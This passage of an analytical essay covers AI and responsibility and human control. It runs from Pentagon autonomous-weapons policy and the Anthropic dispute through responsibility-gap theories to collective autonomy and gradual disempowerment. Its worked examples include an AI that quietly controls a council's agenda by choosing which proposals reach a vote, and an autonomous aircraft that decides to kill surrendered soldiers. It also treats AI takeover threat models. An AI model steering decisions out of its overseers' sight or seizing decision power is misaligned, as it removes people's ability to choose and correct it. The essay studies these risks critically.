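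The command does not exist yet. The president can create it, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass a law to give it the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command's approved mission is to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned drone, so the plan doesn't by itself show that the Pentagon means to let more weapons choose their targets.

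The Pentagon's updated weapons directive will be better evidence of how much human control remains. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version was still not public in late September, according to Segye Ilbo.

The same June memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The order bears on a dispute between the government and Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic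 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

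The government can reasonably claim that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. A commander also needs to know that a company won't change or withdraw a tool during an operation. But the developer often understands a model's weaknesses better than anyone in the armed forces, and tracing requires someone with that understanding. A general who overrules the developer's warning that a model can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians keeps formal authority over the weapon but may have less control over what it does.

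Even a restriction that the Pentagon accepted might have applied only to autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. Claude could then still have helped identify those 1,000 targets in Iran, as long as a person selected each one for attack.

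## Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm?

If a drone aimed at a fuel truck also kills the children in a school bus beside it, people may mean different things when they ask who was responsible. Someone is causally responsible if her actions helped cause the deaths. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame for them, and legally responsible if a court can punish her or make her pay. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury but may deserve no blame, and his insurer may still have to pay.

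A person can usually be blamed for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what might follow from their actions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies this to ordinary objects. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, and society bears the loss.

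### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued that people can't assign responsibility in this way for machines that go on learning while in use. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if she could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines change their own rules while people are using them, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully foresee.
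3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict and control everything such a machine does.
4. So these machines will cause some harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

He called this the responsibility gap. He expected it to widen, because simpler machines can't do the same jobs and most people would not want to leave those jobs undone.

In one hypothetical example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, learns that galloping saves its battery and gallops into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would.

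A company that sells a robot able to change its own walk, for use in small flats, can predict that the robot will sometimes run into a child, and can limit its speed. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But the company can be to blame without knowing exactly what will go wrong, just as someone who drops bricks from a roof is to blame for injuring a passer-by even if he didn't know whom he would hit.

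Many current AI agents also don't fit Matthias's second premise as written, because the underlying model stays the same while people use it. They are still hard to predict, since nobody can fully understand how they work or list all the situations they will meet. A small change to the premise would therefore cover them.

### Sparrow's argument about killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft correctly identifies them as no threat but calculates that guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when no pilot made the decision.

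1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally be held justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses, because they could neither predict nor control the choice.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because her orders influence the choice but do not determine it.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
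5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, whose grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths normal.

He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their officers do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them. He thought the weapons of 2007 still resembled long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a drone that merely follows a truck someone has selected.

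### Five replies

Many philosophers reply that people remain responsible for choosing to use the machine. This reply challenges Matthias's first premise by denying that blame requires control over the particular thing the machine did. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, adapts an example from Ezio Di Nucci in which hospital managers let a program divide their budget among treatments. The managers would be responsible if they had divided it badly themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a program should change that. Danaher answers that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when the choice itself is blameworthy.

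Each view is right about some cases. Managers who bought an untested program deserve blame for what it does, but managers who tested a program thoroughly and were unlucky do not. In the second case, the failure resembles the loss of the Mars rover. Daniel Tigard, as Danaher reports, argues that it is a mistake to demand a culprit when nobody is a fitting target for blame.

Critics can make a similar reply to Sparrow's third premise, that the commander is not responsible, by arguing that commanders and firms are answerable for the risks they accept. Sparrow thinks this treats a weapon that chooses its targets as if it were merely inaccurate, and so punishes officers for decisions they didn't make. His own comparison to child soldiers weakens this objection, because most people would blame an officer who gave rifles to ten-year-olds for the villagers they shot, even though he didn't choose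 the victims. The argument for holding the officer responsible fails only if he had good reason to think the weapon would work as intended.

Institutions can also assign responsibility by role in advance, just as a ship's captain answers for the crew's actions. Someone has then agreed to answer for the machine, which challenges the idea that nobody is left to hold responsible. This arrangement is fair only if the role includes the power to test, restrict and stop the machine.

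Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable care. This doesn't dispute the argument's premises, but it makes the conclusion less serious. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, so he did not address the possibility that a victim could be compensated when nobody was at fault. Strict liability is a weaker answer to Sparrow, because relatives who receive a payment still don't learn who decided to kill, or why.

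Danaher argues that not every responsibility gap is bad. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may feel guilty whichever she saves. If a reliable machine chose instead, no doctor would have to feel that guilt, provided people did not then look for someone to blame. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and wants open discussion before anyone delegates them. He also accepts that companies may misuse the argument to disguise their own decisions as the machine's.

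The weakness of this argument is that someone has to choose the criteria the machine applies. If a hospital sets it to favour patients with more years to live, the hospital has already made the tragic choice for every future pair of patients. The machine can spare the doctor at the bedside from making that choice, but the people who set the rule should still have to defend it.

### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can also weaken other forms of responsibility.

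| Gap | What may be missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency that relies on a private company's software |
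| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. An insurance fund could compensate the crash victims, but the doctor still couldn't explain her diagnosis. Software that gave reasons would help her, but it wouldn't make an engineer care about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps can appear without machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced them long before AI because so many people contributed to each decision. Their preferred remedy is to design whole organisations for meaningful human control, using the tracking and tracing conditions that Santoni de Sio helped to develop for weapons.

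### The moral crumple zone

When no one is clearly responsible for a harm, people may still blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. This differs from Chiodo's account, in which the scapegoat is the machine.

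One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the plane. One of them raised the nose, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning returned whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

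The French investigators listed training and the design of the cockpit's feedback among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the faulty sensors on this model, but had not yet replaced them on this plane. Elish adds that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can count as having failed when the handover goes wrong.

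The pilots had enough information to react, as Elish accepts, so some criticism of them is fair. It becomes unfair when it leaves out the people who designed a job in which pilots mostly watch a computer fly and must then suddenly rescue the plane.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had installed its own experimental driving system in a Volvo. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, and that the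 employee was watching a television programme on her phone.

Uber both developed the system and deployed it on public roads. The table lists the two roles separately because different companies hold them in other cases.

| Party | Causal responsibility | Moral responsibility | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the user) | Didn't watch the road or brake in time | Considerable, since watching was her job | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
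| Uber as developer | Built software that misidentified Herzberg, and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking | Considerable, mainly for removing a safeguard without fully replacing it | Settled with Herzberg's family; prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges |
| Uber as deployer | Tested the car on public roads with poorly supervised operators | Considerable, since it could foresee that operators would stop paying attention | The same settlement and decision |
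| Driving system | Kept driving towards Herzberg | None | None |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona.

Uber knew that an experimental system would make mistakes, which is why it put an operator in the car. Nobody could have predicted that the software would misidentify this particular woman, but mistakes of some kind were expected. Several people therefore deserved blame, and this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

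The operator only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive, so she had more control than the term suggests. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, as Volvo's test-track experiments also found, and did little to help her do it. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person convicted.

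If a separate company had developed the software, it could have said it relied on Uber to supervise the operators, and Uber could have said it relied on the developer's tests. A contract can settle in advance who pays in such a dispute, but not who deserves blame, and both companies might deserve it.

### The Accountability Horizon

The Tempe case involved one car and one operator. Companies now run groups of AI agents that respond to one another and to their human supervisors. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that once these agents are autonomous enough, nobody can legitimately divide responsibility among the individuals involved.

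Suppose one AI agent forecasts prices, a second trades on the forecasts, and a human trader corrects the first agent after seeing the results. The three form a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure how often each AI agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's "compound autonomy". An agent that scores 0.875 and 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.7.

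They set four requirements for a legitimate division of responsibility:

1. Only those who affected an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share may be greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one individual must have a share that is more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and a policy of its own. It further assumes that individuals have some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it, and that the feedback around the loop settles into a single stable pattern.

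Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. If the loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most

n(1 − Λ)

In a loop of three members with a Λ of 0.7, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth belongs to nobody. The total is always below 1 when Λ is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three, the Accountability Horizon. Better audits can't close the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

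None of the paper's three basic examples, which use invented numbers, crosses the threshold. The hospital has a Λ of 0.175 and the trading firm 0.621, both with loops of three, while the government office has no loop. Tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups confirm that the formulas behave as expected, but do not show that they describe any real organisation.

The limit on foresight is the weakest step. In the trading example, it means no member of the loop can give a crash a probability above 38 per cent. The absence of a crash depends on the same loop, so the same limit applies to it. But the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the limit can't hold for every outcome, and the theorem does not follow in general. People can often foresee a result without being able to follow the process behind it. A casino, for example, knows that it will make money even though it can't predict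 a single spin of the wheel.

The second requirement is also too strict. Suppose a man fires into a crowd, knowing he has a one in ten chance of killing someone, and a woman dies. Under this requirement, he could bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for her death, and nobody would bear the rest, even though no AI was involved.

Real organisations differ from the model in other ways. The model contains only individual people and AI agents, so a company itself can't be responsible. It treats some outcomes as independent of everyone outside the loop, but the managers who bought the trading agents and set their limits affect every trade. Adding people to a loop also raises the threshold, which reaches 0.9 for a loop of ten. In practice, involving more people usually makes it harder to say who was responsible.

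Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge some of these limits, noting that courts can already hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm, and that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible together. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to prevent agents from adapting to their human reviewers within the same round of decisions. That would make it easier to tell afterwards what the agent and the reviewer each did.

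### Could the AI itself be answerable?

The driving system in Tempe helped cause a death, but blaming it would have been pointless. To deserve blame, a machine would have to respond to moral reasons and see itself as a fair target of blame, as Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires of people.

Sparrow argues that a machine would have to be able to suffer to be held responsible, because otherwise nothing done to it would count as punishment. Its suffering would have to matter enough morally that people who punished the wrong machine would owe it compensation. An army would then have as much reason to grieve for its robots as for its soldiers, and would lose much of its reason for building them.

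The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy, and that whether this gives people a reason to punish them depends on why people punish one another. If the aim is to prevent further crimes, retraining a robot might achieve that without any suffering. Danaher reports that List compares some AI systems to organised groups. People hold companies, for example, responsible even though a company has no feelings apart from those of its members.

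Holding an AI system legally responsible would require much less than blaming it. A legislature could let victims sue an AI system if the system had money or insurance, a lasting identity that its copies did not share, and someone who had to carry out the court's orders. The system would not need to understand what it had done. Such a law could also help companies avoid paying, because a firm could assign its most dangerous system a small fund and refuse to pay for any harm beyond it.

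Even if a machine deserved blame for causing harm, that would not excuse anyone else. A haulage company that knowingly hires a reckless driver shares the blame for his crashes, even though the driver is responsible for his own actions. A company that knowingly released a reckless machine would likewise share the blame for the harm it caused.

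## Is autonomy lost by individuals or by societies?

A society can lose control to machines without an accident, a victim or anyone to blame. Suppose a town lets an AI system plan its buses. The average wait falls from 14 minutes to nine, and passengers are pleased. Five years later, nobody at the council could draw up a timetable, and the buses serve the shopping centre better than the hospital, though nobody remembers deciding that they should. The town now has less say over its buses, even though no passenger has lost much personal autonomy.

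The town has lost some of its collective autonomy, which is a group's or society's capacity to set its own rules and direction. Work on AI ethics has mostly dealt with individuals. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) considers this a shortcoming, because people's capacity to govern themselves also depends on the institutions and social norms around them. He wants AI systems that support collective autonomy and that people can override.

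### Which humans should decide?

Almost everyone can agree that humans should retain the power to decide, partly because the claim doesn't specify which humans. The decide-to-delegate model is ambiguous in the same way.

For passengers on a bus network to keep their autonomy, they must be able to ignore the journey an AI system suggests and go another way, which a well-designed app can allow. For the network's operators to keep theirs, the controllers at the depot need the authority, time and knowledge to overrule the timetable when a road floods.

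If "society" means the citizens together, voters need a council that can set the system's goals, see which plans the system rejected and replace the supplier. Bryson argues in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* that people's autonomy depends on their capacity to enforce accountability. The town's voters can do little to enforce it if neither the council nor the supplier will say who ranked the shopping centre above the hospital.

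Control is harder to define for humanity as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control system. It therefore describes control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. Losing control of one town's buses would hardly affect that capacity, but little of it would remain if most companies and public bodies relied on systems that nobody could redirect.

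Meeting one of these demands can mean failing another. A controller who overrules the system to keep a bus running past his own house keeps a human in charge but leaves the other residents worse off. If three people owned the company that planned every town's buses, humans would still be making the decisions, but citizens would not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that AI agents could shift power to a small group or away from humans entirely.

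### Relational autonomy and Ubuntu

The demand that each user decide fits a picture of the autonomous person as someone who forms her values by herself and mainly needs others to leave her alone. Critics have attacked this picture for decades. According to Noema, the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in the 1980s that it reflected a male idea of the self and left out care for others. The political theorist Michael Sandel called this person the "unencumbered self", who supposedly exists before any ties to family or community.

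Relational theories of autonomy start from those ties. A child learns to weigh reasons because adults ask for hers and listen to the answers. An adult whose husband and employer treat her opinions as worthless may stop trusting her own judgement, even if nobody forbids her anything. On these theories, other people can damage someone's autonomy without removing any options, and can also restore it. A machine could have the same effects by changing how people treat one another. If the bus system answers every complaint with a polite automatic message, residents may stop thinking of themselves as people who have a say.

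The central idea of Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa, is expressed in a well-known Nguni saying that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, people become fully persons by taking part in a community and caring for its members. In 2023, the researchers Sábëlo Mhlambi and Simona Tiribelli drew on Ubuntu to criticise the individualistic idea of autonomy behind much of AI ethics. They argued that it is poorly suited to recognising the harm AI does to communities and marginalised groups, and proposed a relational idea of autonomy in its place.

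The bus example shows how an individualistic test can miss a loss of autonomy. Suppose most passengers agree to share their location with the system, which then plans routes around their journeys. Elderly residents without smartphones don't appear in the data, so the system removes their stop. Every passenger who shared data gave informed consent, and nobody deceived or coerced the elderly residents. Someone who starts from relationships would immediately ask who has been cut off from whom. An individualist can also object that the residents lost an option, but only after looking beyond the people who consented.

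Relational autonomy belongs to an individual, however much she depends on others for it, while collective autonomy belongs to a group. A group can have collective autonomy even when some of its members have very little autonomy of their own.

### Castoriadis and the self-instituting society

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis tried to connect the autonomy of individuals with that of societies. He held that every society creates its own institutions and norms out of a shared imagination. Money and marriage, for instance, exist only because people keep treating them as real. According to Noema, when an interviewer asked him in 1990 whether this left any room for individual autonomy, he replied that the idea of a person free of all outside influence was "a philosophical fantasy", and that autonomy is a continuing process.

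In his view, all societies make their own rules, but most hide this from themselves by attributing the rules to gods, ancestors or nature. An autonomous society knows that it made its laws and keeps asking whether they are good. It needs members who can question what they grew up with, and people can do this only if their society teaches them to.

In this sense, the town could lose its autonomy to a machine that has no desires. When residents ask why the hospital route has gone, a councillor may answer that the system rated it inefficient. That rating depends on how much someone decided a hospital visit was worth compared with a shopping trip. If everyone forgets that people made that choice and could change it, the town is treating the system as the source of its rules, as Castoriadis said some societies treat gods and ancestors.

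### The individualist reply

Individualists can answer that a community that governs itself may govern its members badly. John Stuart Mill warned in 1859 that a majority can be as oppressive as a king, and that social pressure can be worse than law because it leaves fewer ways to escape. A town could openly debate whether to let an AI system assign everyone's job, approve the plan by a large majority, and revise the rules every year. The town would have a great deal of collective autonomy, but a resident who wanted to be a carpenter would have lost much of his individual autonomy.

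The same worry applies to an account that makes personhood depend on community. A young woman who wants to leave her village, or to love someone her family rejects, may hear that she is failing to become a full person. Defenders of Ubuntu can reply that a community which oppresses its members isn't showing the care that the tradition requires. That answers the worry in principle, but someone still has to decide whether a particular community is caring or oppressive, and the young woman has good reason to want a say in that decision.

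Noema's article strongly criticizes the idea of the independent self but still supports keeping informed consent, freedom of conscience and the presumption of personal responsibility. Those protections matter most when the group is sure that it is right. Collective control over AI therefore can't replace individual rights against it, but those rights can't do the job of collective control either. For example, a resident's right to take a taxi doesn't bring back the hospital route.

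### How sensible choices add up

Each member of a group can have good reason to delegate even though the group loses control when they all do. Suppose the town asks its 10,000 adults whether to spend spare money on the hospital route or on a night bus. Answering properly takes half an hour, and a single answer almost never changes the result. Most people have a personal AI assistant that has learned a lot about them and could answer for them, so 9,000 people let it.

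Of the 10,000 residents, 5,100 prefer the hospital route and 4,900 the night bus, and the 9,000 who delegate are divided in the same proportions. The assistants misreport their owners' preference three times in 100. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, about 138 hospital supporters are counted as night-bus supporters, and about 132 night-bus supporters are counted as hospital supporters. The mistakes nearly cancel, so the hospital route still wins.

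But most of the assistants may run on the same model. If that model tends to predict that people want a night bus, all 270 mistakes could favour the night bus. The hospital route would then get 4,830 votes and the night bus 5,170, a result that most residents didn't want. Yet no resident would have been foolish to rely on an assistant, because each assistant was 97 per cent reliable and one vote hardly counted.

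The number of different models a society relies on therefore matters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* predicts that a few companies and models will dominate at first, so a few models will in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to the variety of its parts, which tended to fail in different ways. People make far more mistakes than the assistants in this example, but their mistakes differ from person to person.

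### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, have tried to measure this kind of loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, and describe power in terms of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

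Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. They identify three ways AI can change these figures.

- *Human disenfranchisement*: fewer people take part in decisions, because machines now handle them.
- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems join the group that decides.
- *AI agenda control*: an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

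The model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every member of that coalition has a veto, and nobody outside it can affect any choice.

The end state alone can't show that people have lost control. A human dictator also fits the description, as does a jury that must be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is all 12 jurors. Whether people have lost control also depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone outside it can change the rules, as a parliament can for juries.

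In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that a loss of power to AI might be permanent because AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three reasons are plausible, but they depend on facts about AI and institutions that can't be established mathematically by counting coalitions.

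The approach works best where someone can list a group's members and their options, as with a court, a board or a parliament. Moon and Boudreaux consider their measures applicable to a wide variety of decisions, but it is hard to say who belongs to the group that decides which songs become popular or what bread costs.

### A committee of five

Suppose five residents sit on the committee that oversees the town's buses. They decide by majority, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, independently of the others. One member's vote changes the result only if the other four split two to two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 37.5 per cent of the time.

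The council now replaces its members with AI systems, one at a time. The systems might vote independently, or they might be copies of one model that always vote alike.

| AI members | Chance that a given human's vote is decisive, if AIs vote independently | Chance that at least one human's vote is decisive, if AIs vote independently | Chance that a given human's vote is decisive, if AIs vote alike | Minimal decisive coalitions that are all human, out of 10 |
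|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 4 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 56.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | No humans left | 0% | No humans left | 0 |

If the AI systems vote independently, the last human on the committee has exactly as much voting power as she had at the start. Measuring her power alone would therefore miss the loss, which appears only in the figures for humans as a group.

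If the AI systems vote alike, the third replacement matters most. The three humans left after two replacements can still win any vote by agreeing, but after a third, human votes can't change any outcome. That includes a vote to restore their colleagues' seats, which the committee would also decide by majority. The council could still intervene, as long as it hasn't replaced its own members in the same way.

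The size of the smallest decisive coalition is three in every row, so that measure would not reflect the change at all. It would change if the council instead removed people by abolishing seats because software now does most of the work. As fewer people have any power, each remaining person has more. With three human members, each is decisive half the time, and a single remaining official is decisive every time.

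These percentages describe the voting rule, not real people, who often agree with one another. A member whose colleagues nearly always vote unanimously will rarely be decisive, with or without AI.

### When the AI writes the shortlist

In the next case, all five residents have their seats back. An AI system reads the proposals and gives the committee the best two to vote on. Three proposals are worth considering: the hospital route, the night bus and cheaper fares. The members rank them as follows.

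| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Hospital route | Night bus | Cheaper fares |
| Two members | Night bus | Cheaper fares | Hospital route |
| One member | Cheaper fares | Hospital route | Night bus |

If the shortlist contains the hospital route and the night bus, the hospital route wins three votes to two. If it contains the night bus and cheaper fares, the night bus wins four to one. If it contains cheaper fares and the hospital route, cheaper fares win three to two. The system can therefore make any of the three proposals win by choosing which one to leave out, even though only humans vote and they all vote sincerely.

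Majority preferences don't always form a cycle like this. If one proposal would beat each of the others, the system can stop it only by leaving it off the list. A proposal that every member ranks last, such as selling the buses, would lose to anything else on the list, so the system could get it passed only by offering no real alternative.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options they never see. Counting votes wouldn't reveal it either, since all ten minimal coalitions on the committee still consist entirely of humans. An analyst would have to ask whether the five residents could adopt a proposal that the system had left out. If they couldn't, even unanimously, they aren't decisive for that proposal, regardless of the voting rule.

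An AI system that shortlists proposals for a council does a necessary job that human officials have always done. Members can ask an official what she left out, and they can get the same information from the system if the council requires it to list rejected proposals with reasons. If any two members could restore a rejected proposal, the system would lose most of its hidden power over what the council considers while keeping most of its usefulness.

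### Gradual disempowerment

A committee can correct a mistake if the institutions around it still work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken all of these institutions at once, without a sudden seizure of power.

They begin with the reasons economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people now. Some are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others arise because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse.

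If AI does the work instead, people lose that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect social systems to then drift away from what people want, and AI to pursue more effectively whatever harmful results those systems already reward. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws, while AI-made entertainment persuades viewers that the change is natural. The process could end with people permanently unable to influence what happens or even to support themselves.

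Competition explains why people might go along with this. Suppose two firms bid to run the town's buses. One keeps two experienced planners who check the AI system's work, and asks for £2.1 million a year. The other has dismissed its planners and asks for £2 million. The council is short of money and takes the cheaper bid, so the first firm dismisses its planners before the next round. The town has then lost the last people who understood its bus network, though neither the council nor the firms intended that.

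The council could prevent this by requiring every bidder to employ planners, since the cost would then put no firm at a disadvantage. National laws can do the same for whole industries. Competition between countries, especially between their armies, is harder to control because no government can impose such a rule on all of them.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that acted entirely in their interest. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. He argues that once AI systems make better decisions than people do, it will seem illogical for people to decide for themselves, so they will hand over more and more decisions and lose the skills to take them back.

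Krook's argument is about every individual's autonomy at once, while Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on what people can do together. Krook's argument also assumes that a better result is always a reason to give up a decision, which Raz denied for choices such as whom to marry. But the comparison with conservatorship does identify a real difference, because a person under a conservatorship can ask a court to end it, and nobody has said which court could hear such a request from humanity as a whole.

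### Votes, ownership and aligned AI

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of company through which AI agents could do business. It considers the objection that such companies could lead to gradual disempowerment by coming to control much of the economy. It argues that the remedy is political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is partly a reply to this, because they suggest that votes are effective only while governments need the voters. British monarchs still give their formal assent to every law but have long had almost no say in what the laws contain. This comparison supports the idea of a quiet loss of power less than it first seems to, because the monarchy lost its powers partly through force and not just through delegation. Parliament's forces fought and executed Charles I, and an invasion drove out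 James II.

Retired people are another problem for the argument. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway's government has received enormous oil revenues since the 1970s, which made it less dependent on taxpayers, and it has remained a democracy. Both cases suggest that votes can protect people whom a government doesn't need. But pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to grow old, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police, and no country has tested what happens when a government needs hardly anybody.

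Ownership might also preserve people's influence. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, people could own the companies and have other AI systems invest for them. That would help those with shares, but their property would depend on a state willing to enforce it, as property does now, and they would have less to fall back on if they lost it. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn wages, which she couldn't do if her labour were worth nothing.

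Shares are also very unequally distributed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want). This gives citizens little reassurance, because if a few owners controlled everything, humans would still be in charge but most people would have lost their say.

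The same response questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Most patients would agree if the bus system got more of them to hospital on time than the committee did. But whether the handover is bad depends on whose wishes the AI follows. It would plan a different network depending on whether it was aligned with the bus company, the council or each passenger, so the town still needs a way to choose among them.

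People also disagree about whether self-government has value beyond its results. Krook holds that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. Someone who cares only about results would let the best planner, human or not, run the town's buses, and would want a way to dismiss it if it got worse.

Almost everyone can accept that last condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over control to it isn't enough. By this standard, the town hasn't permanently lost its autonomy, since it could hire planners from elsewhere and train its own. Recovery would be much harder if every other town had dismissed its planners too.

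### What would reveal a loss?

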